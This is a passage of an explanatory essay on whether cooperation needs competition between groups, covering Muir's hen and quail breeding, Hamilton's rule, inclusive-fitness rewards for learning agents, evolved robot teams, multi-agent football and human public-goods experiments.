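Both egg figures are for the selected line, though some accounts wrongly attribute the 91 to a control group. Muir kept an unselected control line, but housed its hens one to a cage. Their mortality in generation 6 was 9.1%, so the selected hens survived in shared cages about as well as unselected hens did alone. Muir suggests that the selected hens may no longer need their beaks trimmed.

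These figures don't include unselected hens in shared cages, so better feed or care might explain some of the change. But Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, recall that breeding from the best individuals of the same original stock made survival worse. That makes it much harder to credit the improvement to better care.

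The hen experiment is good evidence that selecting groups can produce cooperation, or at least restraint, that selecting individuals destroys. It is weaker evidence for the defender's reply, because the families lived in separate cages and couldn't peck each other or take each other's food. The families were rivals only in the way the ten bridge designs were, since Muir had a limited number of places for breeding birds.

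### Groups or relatives?

The birds in each cage were half-sisters, so there is another way to explain the result. A gene that makes a hen gentler may cost her some food, but it helps cage-mates who are likely to carry the same gene. Biologists call this kin selection. Hamilton's rule, named after W. D. Hamilton, says that a gene for helping will spread if:

r × b > c

Here c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to those it helps, and r is how closely related they are. For the two groups of ten, r can be measured by how much more often cooperators are grouped with cooperators than defectors are. The average cooperator's group is 68% cooperators and the average defector's is 32%, so r is 0.36. Cooperation spreads because rb is 0.36 × 5 = 1.8, which is more than the cost of 1. The rule and the Price equation give the same answer because they are different ways of counting the same offspring.

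Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper about the hens, describe the line as selected on "kin's group performance", which fits either account. The choice between the accounts matters for the defender's reply. Kin selection requires only that relatives receive help more often than they would by chance, so it doesn't need distinct groups, let alone competing ones.

Muir and colleagues tested the effect of relatedness in Japanese quail, which also fight and sometimes eat one another. They kept 16 birds to a cage and bred from those with the best estimated genes for weight at 43 days, counting a bird that died early as weighing nothing. Cage-mates were half-siblings in one line and all had different fathers in the other.

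When birds were caged with relatives, their weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of breeding. In mixed cages the rise was 0.13 grams, too small to distinguish from no change. In the later rounds, 6.6% of the birds in family cages died, against 8.5% in mixed cages. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* explains that housing matters so much because a bird's weight depends partly on how its cage-mates treat it. If they are its relatives, its weight also reflects the kind of behaviour that its own genes produce.

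Putting relatives in one cage made cage-mates more closely related, but it also made selection depend partly on the whole cage's performance, because the breeding method estimated each bird's genes partly from its relatives' weights. Muir and colleagues estimate the influence of group performance at 0.23, on a scale where 0 ignores cage-mates and 1 counts only the whole group. The tenfold difference therefore can't show how much relatedness alone would have achieved.

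Selection between groups can also work when group members are unrelated. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes experiments by Michael Wade, who put flour beetles into groups at random and selected groups for larger or smaller populations. This changed population size in both directions, but selecting individual beetles didn't work. Group selection is harder in the wild. Muir and colleagues say that it works best when groups are small, rarely exchange members and die out completely when they fail, and that most biologists think these conditions are rare. Their calculations suggest that milder forms, which give weight to both the group and the individual, could be common.

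### Giving relatives' interests to a learning agent

A programmer can build kinship into an agent's reward without breeding the agents. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each learning agent a made-up genotype, a short string of numbers. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus its opponent's payoff multiplied by the fraction of positions at which their genotypes matched. This imitates inclusive fitness, which counts an animal's effect on its relatives as well as on itself.

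In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. An agent with this reward should therefore cooperate whenever 3h is greater than 1. If genotypes have six positions, it should help an opponent that matches it at three positions but not an opponent that matches it at only one position.

Rosseau and colleagues ran the experiment with 64 agents, one for each possible genotype with six positions and two variants at each position. The agents could tell their opponents apart but couldn't see anyone's genotype, so they had to learn by trial whom to help. They ended up cooperating with the opponents for whom Hamilton's rule predicts cooperation. Without the added term, they all defected.

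That match is less surprising than it sounds, because the rule follows from the reward by simple algebra. The experiment does show that separate learners can find the right behaviour. None of the 64 genotypes died out or spread, and no group of agents beat another. The agents were willing to help because of a line of code, so at least some cooperation between otherwise selfish learners needs no competition between groups. The defender could say that the line of code copies something evolution produced through competition. That may be true, but the agents can cooperate without going through that competition themselves.

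### Which teams of robots learned to cooperate

In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (2009), Waibel, Keller and Floreano tested whether it is better to select teams or individuals. They simulated small wheeled robots that pushed tokens towards a white wall. One robot could push a small token, but a large token needed at least two robots. Each robot's genome was a string of 256 bits that set the connections in the simple neural network that steered the robot.

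Each population had 100 teams of ten robots. In some populations teammates were clones, and in others each robot had its own genome. The program chose parents for the next generation by either individual or team scores, which made four combinations. Waibel and colleagues ran each combination 20 times on each of three tasks, for 300 generations per run.

| Task | Who scored | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
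| Six small tokens | The robot that pushed the token | Mixed teams, individual selection |
| Four large tokens | Every member of the team | Clones, either level of selection |
| Six small and four large tokens | As above for each kind | Clones, either level of selection |

Mixed teams had an advantage on the small tokens because they tested ten times as many genomes. When the researchers removed this difference, mixed teams with individual selection did no better than clone teams. On the large tokens, the best clone teams scored up to 70% higher than the best mixed teams.

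For teams of clones, it made no difference whether the program selected individuals or teams. All ten robots had the same genome, so picking one meant picking the team, and no robot could spread its genes at a teammate's expense. Mixed teams with team selection did poorly on every task because a good robot can belong to a bad team, which makes it hard to assign credit to individual robots.

The third task was a social dilemma. Every robot got a point for a large token no matter which robots pushed it, so the robots that did best within a mixed team left the large tokens to others and collected small ones. With individual selection, mixed teams picked up most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones.

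Waibel and colleagues then showed that individual selection supported cooperation in mixed teams as long as the cooperating robots got the points. They evolved the teams for 300 generations, giving 5 points to each of the two robots that pushed a large token, and the teams learned to push large tokens. Then the researchers gave 1 point to each of the ten team members instead. The total for a large token was still 10, but by generation 500 the robots collected more small tokens than large ones, and the teams' scores had dropped.

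Each team had the arena to itself, and its score depended only on the tokens it moved. The best teams on the cooperative tasks therefore evolved with no competition between teams except in the selection of parents. The results may not extend to teams whose members need different skills, which clones with such simple controllers might struggle to develop. The researchers also didn't test teams of partly related robots.

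### Two-a-side football

Teams can also learn to cooperate by playing against each other. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), Liu, Lever and colleagues trained a population of 32 agents to play simulated football. For each match, the program picked four agents at random and split them into two teams of two. Each player was a ball with a head and two fixed arms, and it could roll, turn and jump. A match ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

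The agents earned reward for scoring and lost it for conceding. They also earned small rewards for moving towards the ball and for sending it towards the opponents' goal. If an agent's expected win rate against another fell below 47%, it could copy the stronger agent's network and settings, with small random changes. The settings included the weight of each reward, so match results gradually changed what the agents were rewarded for.

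At first the players all chased the ball. Later they gave less weight to moving towards it, spread out, and made passes of more than 10 metres much more often. The researchers also tested a player that had the ball, with two opponents in front of it and a teammate free to one side. Early in training, the agent completed no passes in 100 trials with the teammate on one side, and 31 in 100 with the teammate on the other. Late in training, the same agent completed 76 and 56, so cooperation had improved.

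The program selected individual agents, not teams, so this isn't an example of the defender's reply, though it looks like one. Partners changed from match to match, so an agent that played well with many different partners got a good rating even if some of them were poor. Rivalry instead made passing worthwhile, since a pair with no opponents could just roll the ball into the goal. Liu and colleagues didn't train pairs on a cooperative task without opponents, so the experiment can't show that agents needed opponents to learn to cooperate.

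### Rivalry between human groups

People pass on cooperation through culture as well as genes. According to the theory of cultural group selection, cooperative customs spread when groups copy the customs of more successful groups or lose members to them. Francois and colleagues looked for this process in firms, which compete for customers and close if they fail. They measured cooperation by asking people whether, on the whole, others can be trusted.

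Among 614 American workers, those in more competitive industries were more trusting. Where the share of sales outside the 50 largest firms was 10 percentage points higher, the share of workers who said that people can be trusted was about 1.9 points higher. That could mean that trusting people choose competitive industries. For better evidence, the researchers used changes in state banking laws that made credit easier to get and led to more new firms. States changed their laws in different years, so the researchers compared trust by the number of years before or after each change. Across the states as a whole, trust barely moved for three years after the change and then began to rise. They estimate an increase of 1.6 percentage points a year. German workers who moved into more competitive industries also became more trusting.

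The timing makes a coincidence unlikely. But besides changing the number of rivals, easier credit may make people better off or give them more choice of employer, and either could affect trust.

Francois and colleagues also ran an experiment in France, described in Darwinian Business' *cultural group selection in the workplace* (2018). Twenty people at a time played in pairs, with a new partner in each of 19 rounds. Each player received €10 and could put some into a common pot, which grew by half before the pair split it. In the competitive version, a pair received its pot only if it was at least as large as another pair's. Players put in about twice as much in the first round of the competitive version as in the basic one, and their contributions stayed high instead of falling.

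Suppose both players in each pair put in €5. Each gets €7.50 from the pot and has €12.50 in all. In the ordinary game, a player who puts in €4 instead ends up with €12.75, a gain of 25 cents. In the competitive game, putting in €4 makes the pair's pot smaller than the rival pair's, so the player gets nothing from it and has only €6, a loss of €6.50.

Darwinian Business reports the psychologist Oliver Curry's objection that the result doesn't favour cultural group selection in particular, because nearly every theory of cooperation predicts that people will cooperate more when they gain more from it. Curry also argued that the players had no time to evolve new customs, since they were already contributing more in the first round.

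Eckel and colleagues came closer to selection between groups, because some of their groups could not continue. They put 168 students in Valencia into groups of four to play a similar game for ten rounds. In one version, the third of groups with the lowest earnings had to sit out the next ten rounds. In a second version, students only learned whether their group was in the bottom third. In another, the lowest-earning individuals had to sit out, rather than whole groups.

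| What happened after ten rounds | Average contribution in those rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% |
| Groups learned how they ranked | 42% |
| The lowest-earning individuals sat out | 36% |
| The lowest-earning groups sat out | 92% |

Only the threat to groups made a statistically significant difference. Ranking people individually gave them no reason to contribute, since the player who gives least in a group always earns most. The threatened financial loss was small, because anyone who sat out still received the basic payment each round. This supports the idea that a group must have something to lose, though the loss can be small.

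Selection itself probably had little to do with the result. The threat of elimination worked as an incentive while it lasted. Contributions were above 80% in each of the first ten rounds, before any group had dropped out. When the surviving groups played on without the threat, their contributions fell from 85% to 28%. If the procedure had selected lasting cooperators, they should have kept contributing.

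It also matters whom people compete with. In *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, Liu, Lin and Xin (2014) had acquaintances play a game in which one person entrusts money to another. People competing with members of their own group were less trustworthy than those competing with another group or with nobody.

### A fixed standard in place of a rival

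*Between-group competition and human cooperation* (Puurtinen and Mappes, 2008) used a game with simple payoffs to test how a rival group affects cooperation. In the game, 192 students played in groups of four. Each player received 20 units and could put any number into a group project, which doubled the money and divided it equally among the group. Players got back half of each unit they put in, so each unit cost them 0.5.

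In the competitive version, the program paired groups and compared their total earnings. The richer group received twice the difference, and the poorer group paid the same amount. Contributing one unit raised the group's total by 1 and so improved its transfer by 2, or 0.5 for each member, which exactly cancelled the contributor's private cost. Average earnings over ten rounds rose from 251 to 333, which means players contributed about 13 of their 20 units each round instead of 5.

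A fixed number could replace the rival group's total, such as 133, about what a group earned per round in the competitive version. Each group would receive twice any excess over that number or pay twice any shortfall. One more unit in the project would still bring each member an extra 0.5, so the incentive would be the same, but no group's success would reduce another group's earnings. If the players behaved as they did with rivals, the payments and charges would roughly cancel out.

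None of these studies tested that version. People may enjoy beating another group, and if so, a fixed target would motivate them less. In Valencia, though, telling groups their rank without any consequence had no clear effect.

The drawback of a fixed standard is that somebody has to know where to set it. If the organisers had chosen 80, which a group earns by contributing nothing, they would have paid out far more than they collected. A rival's performance sets the standard automatically. Lazear and Rosen made a similar argument about workers' pay.

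A breeder who selects groups also has trouble setting a fixed standard. A pass mark of 237 eggs per hen would probably have rejected every family in Muir's second generation, while a mark of 91 would have been far too easy by the sixth. Muir could have raised the mark each generation to the previous generation's average, so that each family had to beat that average rather than the other families.

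But comparisons with the past can mislead. In the sixth round of the quail experiment, a bad batch of vitamins made weights drop sharply, and a breeder with a fixed pass mark might have rejected good families as a result. Muir and colleagues could remove the effect by comparing the two lines with each other, since both had eaten the same feed. This comparison requires other groups living under the same conditions, but they don't have to be rivals. A breeder could use a few cages of unselected birds.

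Football is harder to score this way because good play, unlike eggs or tokens, has no natural count. Liu, Lever and colleagues still measured their agents' progress against three teams that they had trained beforehand and then kept fixed. Such teams can serve as a standard, although learners may eventually find ways to exploit them.

The defender's reply is strongest where there is no designer. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe how cells joined to form bodies and insects formed colonies, which biologists call major evolutionary transitions. In their account, competition between these larger units can favour those that suppress conflict among their parts, as a body does when it removes damaged cells. Kin selection may explain part of this, since the cells in a body are usually close relatives, but no designer set a standard for the first animals.

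Designers can sometimes do that job directly. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite programs in which one agent learns to set incentives for a group of selfish learners, though they warn that methods for getting agents to cooperate often fail in unfamiliar situations. A standard or a rule is also the only option for some groups, such as the village with a shared fishery, which may have no rival village but still has to limit its catch.
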